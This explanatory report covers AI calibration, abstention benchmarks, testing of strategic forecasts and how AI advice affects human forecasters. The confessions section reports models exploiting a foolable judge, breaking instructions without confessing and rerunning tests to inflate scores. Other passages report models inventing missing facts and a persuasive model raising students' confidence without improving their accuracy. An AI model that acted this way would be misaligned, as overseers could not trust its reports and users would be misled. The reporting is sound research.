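
The new objective also makes the rule less strict. Suppose a model has a probability p of being right whenever it attempts a problem. It maximizes the objective by always trying when p is at least c, and otherwise trying a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time. With c at 0.8 and p at 0.1, it should still try about 22% of the time. These attempts cause some errors, but they let the model keep learning.

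On AIME, a US school mathematics competition, a model trained with c at 0 got 79.1% of the problems wrong. A model trained with c at 0.8 got 8.9% wrong, and its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower. Assuming the first model answered every problem, it got 20.9% right. The second model would then have answered about 27% of the problems and got two-thirds of those right. That would have kept 85% of the first model's right answers, compared with about 27% if it had declined problems at random.

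A model's coverage is the share of questions it answers, and users may want different levels of coverage. Arora and colleagues trained one model for five levels of caution, which the user selects with an instruction such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." They compared it with a model that was trained with RLCR, the reward for both correctness and calibration, and that declined to answer when its stated confidence was below a threshold. The model with selectable caution got more answers right and fewer wrong. The language models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the result is not yet evidence about the largest ones.

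### Knowing more and admitting ignorance

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested how commercial models balance answering questions against avoiding errors. It asked them 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and business, and told them to answer only if confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and declined questions.

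The table combines results from the 2025 launch with those of the current leader on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Some figures are calculated from the others and are approximate.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
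| Claude Fable 5.2, 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

On a 2025 benchmark, a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered fewer than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a better net score because it declined more often.

Claude Fable 5.2 makes far fewer errors than the 2025 models, mainly because it knows more. When it doesn't get a question right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time rather than declining to answer. The current test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the two years' results aren't strictly comparable, but the harder test makes the rise in knowledge more impressive.

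Other models are much better at declining to answer. Artificial Analysis gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 4%. That rate alone doesn't measure usefulness, because a model that never answered would score 0%.

### Questions that nobody could answer

A model may also need to decline to answer because the question has no answer or leaves out something essential. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 such questions. One gives a drug's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, without stating the dog's weight. The researchers made some maths and science questions unanswerable by deleting the information needed to solve them.

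Two reasoning models declined to answer 24% less often on average than the versions without reasoning training, even on maths and science. Letting one of them reason for longer, up to 4,096 tokens, helped it solve more of the answerable problems but did not make it better at declining, and on one dataset it got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

The models often noticed the problem and expressed doubt in their reasoning, but still gave a definite final answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that models can recognise that a question is unanswerable and still fail to decline it.

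A separate comparison suggests that the reward is part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model with published versions from each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but reinforcement learning for correctness then reduced it. Arora and colleagues' models also reasoned before answering, but they were rewarded for declining to answer and learned to write that they weren't confident and stop. The models in *AbstentionBench* are old, so its figures may not apply to current ones. Its automatic judge was also imperfect, agreeing with human labels 88% of the time.

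### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that gives a model a reason to admit it took a shortcut. After its main answer, the model is asked for a second report, in which it lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores only the honesty of this report, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. OpenAI researchers quoted by Willison (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep the reward for its main answer.

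OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way. In one example, the model had to alternate between sentences of 12 and 18 words. It labelled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" but didn't get the lengths right, then confessed that it had not met the requirement. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all responses, so the share of violations the model didn't confess would be higher. If it had broken instructions in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

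In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a judge that the model could fool. The model increasingly exploited the judge's mistakes in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI argues that this happened because telling the truth was easier than inventing a consistent story.

Confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept. Confessions failed mostly when the model had not detected its own mistake. The method might therefore have exposed the reruns that inflated scores in Epoch AI's test, because those reruns were deliberate. It would probably not have caught Claude Fable 5's faulty completion check, because an honest report based on that check would still have been wrong.

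### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, according to the commentary *Claude's Constitution* (2026). An online guide with the same title lists calibration as part of honesty, along with avoiding "epistemic cowardice", which means staying vague to avoid taking a position. Anthropic also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

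OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Express uncertainty" among its models' default behaviours in 2024. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) describes this as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes.

Both companies test whether their models follow these documents, and OpenAI has reported progress and remaining gaps. These tests cover many principles at once, so a model could do well on honesty overall because it rarely deceives anyone, yet still be overconfident.

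Factual tests are more direct evidence about uncertainty, and they show that a written rule is not enough. OpenAI released o4-mini after publishing the first Model Spec, but the model almost never declined a question on SimpleQA. Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is similar evidence, since it was measured on a test that tells models to answer only when confident.

### Detecting hedges that carry no information

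Rewarding caution can produce a model that hedges everything. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect ECE, as Ann did, but Band and colleagues note that its reliability diagram would be a single point.

One way to test whether hedges in prose carry information is to remove them and see whether readers' forecasts get worse. Suppose two advisers each make 20 claims, of which 14 are true. The first puts "probably" in front of every claim. The second calls ten claims "very likely", of which nine are true, and gives the other ten an even chance, of which five are true. A reader who knows only that 70% of each adviser's claims are true would give every claim 70%, for a Brier score of 0.21. The first adviser's hedges don't change that score, but with the second's the reader can give ten claims 90% and the other ten 50%. This improves the score to 0.17, and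 the difference of 0.04 measures the information in the hedges.

Kent used a simpler version when editing. He deleted the "well" from "may well" and the "distinctly" from "distinctly possible", then asked whether the sentence had lost anything. He thought such words implied odds the writer had no evidence for.

Mixing answerable questions with unanswerable ones also shows whether a model hedges indiscriminately. If half the questions are answerable, a model that always hedges will flag every unanswerable one, but half of its hedges will be unnecessary. *AbstentionBench* can detect this because it includes both kinds of question and counts a caveat as abstaining. The models it tested were usually right when they abstained. Their main fault was answering questions they should have declined.

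## How can strategic advice be tested when few of its predictions resolve?

An adviser can turn part of a strategy into forecasts that resolve within months. For the rest, a client can check whether the probabilities are consistent, the reasoning is sound and the adviser reacts sensibly to new evidence. These checks can expose bad advice, but advice that passes them may still be bad.

### Why strategy is harder to score

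The adviser who tells a maker of heat pumps to enter the Polish market is comparing what will happen if the company enters with what will happen if it doesn't. The company can do only one, so half of the comparison never resolves. Profits may take five years to arrive, and by then a change of government may have mattered more than the decision. Rivals may cut their prices in response. The adviser also chooses what to discuss, so a report could contain ten calibrated forecasts about demand and never mention a competitor's new factory. The survey of forecasting agents by Xu and colleagues excludes commentary that contains no scorable forecast, and much strategic advice contains none.

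A forecast can also change the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid cases that prompts governments to act, which prevents many of the cases. Sometimes any forecast an adviser publishes will be wrong. Suppose an adviser publishes a forecast of a company's chance of success, and a rival reads it. If the forecast is at least 50%, the rival cuts its prices and the true chance falls to 30%. Otherwise, the rival does nothing and the true chance is 60%.

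The paper's solution is a conditional forecast, which gives a separate probability for each possible circumstance. The adviser could say 30% if the rival cuts its prices and 60% if it doesn't. Both numbers can be right whatever the rival does, but only the one whose condition occurs can be tested.

### Turning one decision into forecasts

Suppose the company gains £20 million if the Polish venture succeeds and loses £8 million if it fails. If p is the chance of success, entering pays when:

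20p − 8(1 − p) > 0

p > 8/28 ≈ 29%

Instead of just writing "enter now", the adviser could give these forecasts:

| Forecast | Probability | Resolves |
|---|---|---|
| The government extends its heat-pump subsidy | 70% | December |
| The venture succeeds, if the company enters and the subsidy continues | 50% | In five years |
| The venture succeeds, if the company enters and the subsidy ends | 10% | In five years |
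| At least 40 installers sign up in six months, if the company enters and the subsidy continues | 55% | Six months after entry |

The overall chance of success is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%, which is enough to justify entering, with an expected gain of £2.6 million. But splitting the forecast improves the advice by showing that the decision depends on the subsidy. If the company can wait for the December budget at no cost and enter only if the subsidy continues, its expected gain rises to 0.7 × (0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 8) = £4.2 million.

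The number of installers is an early indicator. To make it useful, the adviser must say beforehand how the result should change the forecast. Suppose 80% of ventures that eventually succeed would reach 40 installers in time, and so would 30% of those that fail. By Bayes' rule, reaching the target raises the chance of success from 50% to 73%. Missing it lowers the chance to:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%

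This is below 29%, so the company should withdraw if most of the money is still unspent. The adviser can now state what would change the recommendation. The company should stay out if the subsidy ends, and withdraw if fewer than 40 installers sign up within six months.

Two of the four forecasts resolve within about a year, so an adviser with many clients would soon have a record, but only for the early stages. An adviser might be good at predicting sign-ups but wrong about how well sign-ups predict profits, and that error would show up only in finished ventures. The optimizer's curse would also bias the record, because clients mostly act on the most optimistic forecasts.

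### Conditional forecasts and causal effects

Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show a client what effect a decision would have. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of a forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election. The forecast could be correct even if a Democratic victory doesn't harm the economy, because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists.

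The company could make the same mistake. Suppose European demand is equally likely to be strong or weak. The company would enter Poland in 80% of the futures with strong demand and 20% of those with weak demand. Its profits rise in 60% of the strong futures and 20% of the weak ones, whether or not it enters. The correct conditional forecasts are:

if it enters: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

if it stays out: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%

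Entering seems to add 24 points but has no effect. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) write the conditional probability as P(Y | X) and the causal one as P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone intervenes to make X happen.

In this example, asking for separate forecasts under strong and weak demand removes the illusion. Experts who spoke to Alexander suggested doing this with many variables at once. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. At least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method would still fail if the adviser left out an important variable.

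### Consistency checks and sure profits

A client can check an adviser's probabilities against one another without waiting for any outcome. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures inconsistency by the profit a trader could be sure of making from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it two contracts for 60p each, one paying £1 if the Democrats win and the other paying £1 if the Republicans win. The trader collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1, so the profit is at least 20p.

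The same method works for conditional forecasts. If the subsidy has a 70% chance of continuing and the venture then has a 50% chance of success, the chance of both must be 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%. Suppose the adviser says 45%. A trader who can buy and sell £1 contracts at the adviser's probabilities makes 10p whatever happens:

| Trade | Subsidy continues, venture succeeds | Subsidy continues, venture fails | Subsidy ends |
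|---|---|---|---|
| Sell "both" for 45p | −55p | +45p | +45p |
| Buy "success if the subsidy continues" for 50p, refunded if it ends | +50p | −50p | 0p |
| Buy half a contract on "subsidy continues" for 35p | +15p | +15p | −35p |
| Total | +10p | +10p | +10p |

Paleka and colleagues tested models from 2024 against ten rules of this kind. They counted an inconsistency as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. On questions from forecasting platforms, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the tests that compared an event with its opposite and 41% of those that used the conditional rule above. Current models may do better.

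Forecasts can be consistent and still be wrong. If the subsidy really has a 20% chance of continuing, an adviser who says 70%, 50% and 35% is consistent but badly wrong. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions, the forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate.

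Still, inconsistency can be a warning sign. Models that followed the conditional rule more closely also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.92 on platform questions and 0.71 on questions generated from news, partly because stronger models do better at both. Comparing an event with its opposite was much less informative, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Conditional checks are therefore the better choice for a client who can run only a few. They work at any time horizon, and the researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

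### Misreading leaders and their incentives

Forecasts that resolve within months can also reveal weaknesses in strategic reasoning. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a backtest of 1,417 questions about late 2025, mostly on geopolitics, policy and economics. Each question came with about 10,000 stored web pages, so the researchers could rerun an agent and follow every step of its research.

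The best agent built on a single model used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers, from the forecasting company FutureSearch, also built a stronger system, with a Brier score of 0.119 to the Claude agent's 0.130 on the same questions. Expert human forecasters reviewed 130 of the Claude agent's worst forecasts, some chosen for their large errors and others because the stronger system had done much better. The comparison helps to separate mistakes from bad luck, since the stronger system had no access to the outcomes either. The experts thought most of the 130 forecasts were good, but found significant errors of strategic reasoning in 24.

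Some errors came from taking leaders at their word. In October 2025, during a two-week warning strike by Nigerian university lecturers, their union's president said that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". The agent gave a 72% chance of a new national strike of at least a week by the end of the year. It had read his statement that the union would meet again before deciding, but omitted it from its final analysis. The stronger system gave 30%, citing progress in the talks and the union's habit of allowing a grace period. The union suspended the warning strike and later signed an agreement.

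Other errors came from overlooking incentives. The agent gave Brazil's lower house a 30% chance of passing a much-delayed bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. Its explanation left out that Brazil would host the COP30 climate summit in November, which gave the government a reason to want the bill passed. The stronger system accounted for this and gave 70%, and the house approved the bill 12 days before the summit. Comparing an adviser with a second one can reveal that the first has left out the most important consideration, which a calibration score can't show.

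The review can't show how common such errors are, because the researchers picked forecasts that had gone badly. It also missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

A pre-mortem, in which a forecaster imagines that the forecast has turned out wrong and asks why, may help. A language model ranked pre-mortems among the three most prominent of ten features in 38% of the stronger system's explanations, compared with 4% to 10% of those from agents built on Claude, Gemini and GPT models. The stronger system had to write its explanations in a set structure, which probably affected the comparison. FutureSearch says it doesn't know whether pre-mortems improve accuracy.

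### Does the reasoning support the forecast?

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) uses a backtest to check for right answers with bad reasons. It scores whether an agent's answer was right, whether its sources were relevant and whether it identified the events that led to the outcome. For the third score, the agent draws a graph of events and their causes before it knows the answer. After the question resolves, another AI system draws its own graph from later articles, and software picks out the five most important events. The agent gets credit for each of these if its own graph includes an event with a similar description and a date within seven days.

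These are the average results for six models:

| What the agent could do | Right answers | Key events found |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – |
| Draw a causal graph | 56.6% | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | – |
| Search and draw a causal graph | 64.4% | 9.8% |

Search improved the answers, but drawing a graph did not. A client who asks an adviser for a full causal story may get an answer that is easier to inspect but no more accurate.

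When agents did both, 63% of the sources behind their right answers were relevant, compared with 48% for wrong answers. With search alone, the figures were 64% and 62%, so the relevance of an agent's sources barely helped show which forecasts to trust. Xu and colleagues add that an agent's conclusions may not follow from its written steps, even when those steps look coherent.

The scores for key events are low partly because the test is strict. Some of the events probably happened after the forecast, so the agent had to predict both the event and its date. The reference graphs also contain mistakes. Human reviewers examined 492 events, accepting 68% and rejecting 23% for factual errors. Chi and colleagues conclude that agents struggle to turn evidence into calibrated probabilities, but they measured only accuracy, Brier scores and logarithmic scores, none of which measures calibration on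 its own.

### Updating by the right amount

A strategy needs revising as evidence arrives, so a client also needs to know whether the adviser updates by the right amount. Igoe and colleagues tested this in their study of biological hypotheses. They showed models up to 16 experimental results, one at a time, and asked for a new probability after each. They compared the changes in the models' log-odds with those the outcomes justified. A slope of 1 means the updates were the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means they were too large.

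Every model overreacted, with slopes from 0.13 to 0.89. In the Polish example, missing the installer target should lower the chance of success from 50% to 22%. A model with a slope of 0.41 would typically make an update about 2.4 times too large and put the chance below 5%. By contrast, Tetlock's political experts, both foxes and hedgehogs, updated less than Bayes' rule required.

The slope of 0.41 came from a model the researchers had trained, which had the best Brier score in the study. A model can therefore forecast well and still update by the wrong amount. Another of their models, trained by reinforcement learning with the Brier score as its reward, had a slope of 0.89, which is consistent with no overreaction. Some models also gave more weight to a result when it came early in the sequence, so a client could present the same evidence in a different order and see whether the advice changes.

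The study also suggests a way to choose early indicators. The researchers used a trained model to calculate which experiment was expected to reduce uncertainty most. The first experiment chosen this way provided about 2.5 times as much information as the best choice by a general-purpose model asked directly to pick one. However, business evidence is messier than the study's short, structured summaries, and the researchers had arranged for half of the hypotheses to be true.

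### Does skill at short questions carry over?

According to Alexander, AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ForecastBench and in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament for people and bots. Questions in both mostly resolve within months. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that it is hard to extrapolate from such tests to real-world forecasting. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, but expected gradual improvement.

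In November 2026, the institute published a larger version of *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), in which 24 models forecast events in a city-building game, a strategy game and a simulated epidemic. Researchers can rerun a simulated world 1,000 times from the same point, with or without a particular action. This lets them estimate the true probability of each outcome, which is impossible in the real world.

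In the strategy game, the models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the future and forecast again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than 5 points, they moved in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But the size of the change was so often wrong that the new forecasts were, on average, no better than the old ones. The new forecasts had an average squared distance from the true probability of 0.119. Ignoring the fact and using the base rate from other games gave 0.064, a smaller error than any model's.

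Most of the models' error must have come from their original forecasts, so this doesn't show that conditions were the main difficulty. Someone who knew the true probability before learning the fact, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015.

The models did better at predicting the effects of an action. In the epidemic, all 23 models that answered every question forecast infections after a vaccination campaign better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But only 7 of the 24 models beat a standard epidemic formula when there was no vaccination.

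The models did worse at long horizons and on rare events. In the city game, errors in numerical forecasts nearly doubled between three and ten game years ahead. In the strategy game, the outcome should exceed a model's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but at 150 turns ahead it did so 56% of the time. The models underestimated growth, as forecasters of AI progress have done, and they made the same error with historical US measles data. They also overestimated the chances of rare events in the city game. Events with an average chance of 1.5% got average forecasts of 5% to 30%, depending on the model.

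Relative skill seems to carry over from the simulations better than calibration does. Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on FutureEval, with a correlation of 0.90, although general ability may explain most of this. Ranking models by their simulation results could help a client choose between AI advisers, but not decide how much to trust the chosen adviser's probabilities.

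The simulations may understate what the models can do, because the researchers mostly used the lowest reasoning setting available. They may also overstate it, because the opponents in the strategy game follow fixed rules, while a real competitor adapts. The simulations also lack a good human comparison so far. In a pilot for the earlier version, the average forecast of ten people did no better than spreading probability evenly over the possible answers.

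There is almost no evidence for real questions about the distant future. The Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked two AI forecasters how likely the rate of respiratory infections in the US was to halve by 2040. They said 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same base rates, and nobody can check the answer until 2040.

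The same systems put the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres, at 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put much of its money and effort into achieving such a treaty. He concluded that AI forecasters are probably unreliable on this kind of question, and admitted that this conclusion looked bad. Until someone measures how well AI forecasters do at long range, clients can use the same argument to dismiss any forecast they dislike.

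### Should every uncertainty have a single probability?

One objection to putting a number on such questions is that a single probability can hide how weak the evidence for it is. The evidence about the Polish venture might support anything from 10% to 60%, and writing "35%" would make the estimate look as if it were based on hundreds of similar ventures. Even Kent's table left room for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that a scientific belief is richer than one probability. This objection is stronger than the common complaint that a forecast of 11% is too precise and nobody could know it, which Astral Codex Ten considers one of the worst objections to forecasting.

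The usual reply is that the company has to decide anyway. Entering is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 29%, so in deciding whether to enter, the company acts as if the chance is above or below that threshold. If the report leaves out the probability, the company still makes this assumption, but without stating it.

This reply proves less than it seems to, because a decision shows only whether the company acted as if the chance were above or below 29%. A cautious company may not act on any single probability. Suppose it judges each bet by whichever probability from 10% to 60% is least favourable to that bet. It would refuse to pay 20p for a contract worth £1 if the venture succeeds, because the chance might be only 10%. It would also refuse to sell that contract for 50p, because the chance might be 60%. Someone with a single probability who refused the first trade would put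 the chance at 20% or less, and so would accept the second. By refusing both trades, the company misses at least one favourable one, whatever the true chance is.

Ranges are also harder to test. An adviser who answers "10% to 60%" to every question will rarely look wrong. A client can ask for both a best estimate, which they can later assess with a proper scoring rule, and a range that shows how weak the evidence is. If the whole range is above 29%, the company can enter without settling on a number. If the range includes 29%, a cheap trial with installers is probably worth more than further argument about the probability.

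## How do confident AI forecasts affect the people who use them?

The harm from a miscalibrated forecast depends on what people decide after reading it. In experiments, consulting an AI model has made some forecasters more accurate and others less accurate. Most people were poor at telling the model's good advice from its bad.

### What a wrong probability costs

Suppose protection costs £10 and prevents a loss of £100, so it is worth buying when the risk is above 10%.

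| Adviser's forecast | True risk | Client buys protection? | Expected cost | Lowest possible expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 15% | No | £15 | £10 |
| 30% | 2% | Yes | £10 | £2 |
| 9% | 11% | No | £11 | £10 |
| 30% | 60% | Yes | £10 | £10 |

The false reassurance in the first row wastes £5, and the needless alarm in the second wastes £8. The last forecast is off by 30 percentage points, the most of the four, but costs nothing because the client buys protection either way. An error wastes money only when the forecast and the true risk fall on opposite sides of the 10% threshold. The waste is then £100 times the gap between the true risk and the threshold. If an adviser's clients have different thresholds, any error could cost one of them money.

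Clients also have their own opinions. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people forecast numbers for a fictional city manager, read advice and forecast again. When the advice came from two AI sources, people gave their first forecast about a third of the weight in their second. With that weighting, a client who thought the risk was 20% would lower her estimate to about 9% after two AI sources forecast 3%. She would go without protection, although her original estimate was closer to the true 15%.

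Liu and Sinchaisri's main theoretical result is that a human adviser who expects a client to consult an AI as well has a reason to exaggerate in the opposite direction from the AI. Suppose the client gives equal weight to her own estimate of 15%, the AI's 3% and the adviser's forecast. If the adviser honestly says 15%, her final estimate is 11%. To bring it to the correct 15%, he has to say 27%. If she never consults the AI, his 27% raises her estimate to 21%.

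### Forecasting with an overconfident assistant

In November 2023, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast six numbers, such as how many commercial flights would be in operation on New Year's Eve (*AI-Augmented Predictions*, 2024). Everyone could consult a chatbot. One group had GPT-4 Turbo, told to reason like a superforecaster. Another had the same model, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model, told not to forecast.

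Average error was 24% lower with the well-designed assistant than in the control group and 28% lower with the overconfident one, but the difference between the two assistants was not significant. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on this result, and some people may have confused computing power with the price of a bitcoin. Without that question, error was 41% lower with the well-designed assistant and 29% lower with the overconfident one, a significant difference. The researchers had not planned to exclude the question, so this comparison is less certain.

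The overconfident assistant's own forecasts were very inaccurate. When the researchers asked it how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December, its answer was 471% too high, compared with 20% for the other assistant. People who used the overconfident assistant still had a lower average error than the control group on five of the six questions. They probably discounted its worst numbers, and even a poor estimate can help someone who doesn't know whether the answer is in the thousands or the millions. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with the model was useful in itself, but Xu and colleagues point out that the study does not isolate the cause.

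Everyone in the experiment had a chatbot, so the results don't show that an overconfident assistant is better than none. The researchers also scored people's best guesses but not their certainty, so the assistant could have made its users both more accurate and more overconfident.

### Executives and Nvidia's share price

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025, with results less favourable to AI. More than 300 managers and executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent share price and privately forecast what it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them to consult ChatGPT or talk in small groups, and asked for a second forecast.

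People who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the peer groups' revised forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. Decimals are a weak measure of confidence, because people can copy them from a chatbot without feeling any surer.

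The experiment is good evidence that ChatGPT raised the forecasts, but much weaker evidence about its effect on accuracy, because every participant forecast the same price. If Nvidia's shares had done better that month, the ChatGPT group might have been more accurate than the other group. Solving this problem would require forecasts of more stocks over more months, rather than more participants.

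Studies of the models' own forecasts make the result more believable. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models overestimate how much recent trends in share prices will continue. Their return forecasts were also too optimistic and their confidence intervals too narrow. *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (Markus' Academy, 2026) adds that rewording the prompt reduced this extrapolation of trends only modestly.

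The executives had just seen the price chart, so they may have had less to gain from a chatbot than people guessing how many flights were in the air. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and Schoenegger and colleagues found that their assistants helped forecasters of different skill levels about equally.

### What readers think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell when a model is likely to be right. The researchers showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was correct. Participants could not see the models' own confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

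When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence scores reached 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right.

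People also trusted the models' answers to multiple-choice questions too much, which may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, probably less often than the participants were used to.

Participants' own judgment did not help them much. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they gave a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model.

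### Newer experiments

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) measured how far a persuasive model could move people's confidence. In the first experiment, 123 students answered questions about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model to argue for an assigned answer, true or false. The last question discussed was one the student had felt unsure about. On that question, the model always argued against the student's answer and was right about half the time.

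The conversations lasted 1.2 minutes on average. Students' confidence in their answer to the last question rose from 21% to 76%, on a scale where 0% meant a pure guess, but their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. In a later experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

Ordinary assistants aren't instructed to win arguments, so these figures show what a model can do rather than what it usually does. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used questions that included forecasts. AI persuaders improved people's accuracy more than human persuaders did when arguing for the truth, and reduced it more when arguing for falsehoods.

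Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, studied forecasts of real events. In this pilot, 77 people in small teams forecast Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams could use one of four models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked with it:

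| Forecaster | Number of people | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Worked without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the AI to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| The four models alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 0.136, barely better than those without it and much worse than the models alone. The nine who used AI to check a guess would have done better by always saying 50%. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their reasoning rather than challenge it.

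The groups are tiny, and Ming formed them after the fact, so the way people used AI may not have caused the differences. The nine best forecasters also scored higher on curiosity and intellectual humility. Because the questions were live on Polymarket, anyone who looked up the price could have matched the market without skill. Ming is preparing a larger replication that will assign people to different ways of using AI where possible.

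Neither study repeats the earlier experiments with one of today's best models. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. Following their forecasts should therefore give people better results than following the models in these experiments did. Their greater accuracy could also make their remaining mistakes harder to resist.

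### When many people ask similar models

Averaging cancels less error when forecasters make similar mistakes. Suppose 100 analysts forecast a company's sales, and each analyst's error has a standard deviation of £10 million. If their errors are independent, the average forecast's error has a standard deviation of £1 million. If they all consult similar models and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation is about £7.1 million, and adding more analysts barely reduces it.

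The experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues gives mixed evidence that an overconfident assistant can improve individual forecasts but worsen the group's median forecast. With the Bitcoin question excluded, people who used the overconfident assistant had a lower average error than the control group (0.47 compared with 0.67, in standardised units), but their median forecast had a larger error (0.28 compared with 0.15). This is probably because they made similar mistakes, which taking the median could not remove. With the Bitcoin question included, their median forecast was more accurate than the control group's.

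Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested whether different companies' models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula used earlier for related questions, three such models count as only about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of models.)

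The correlation overstates how similar the models' judgements are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors, even if the events are fair coin tosses. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but a fair comparison would use the same questions and definition of error.

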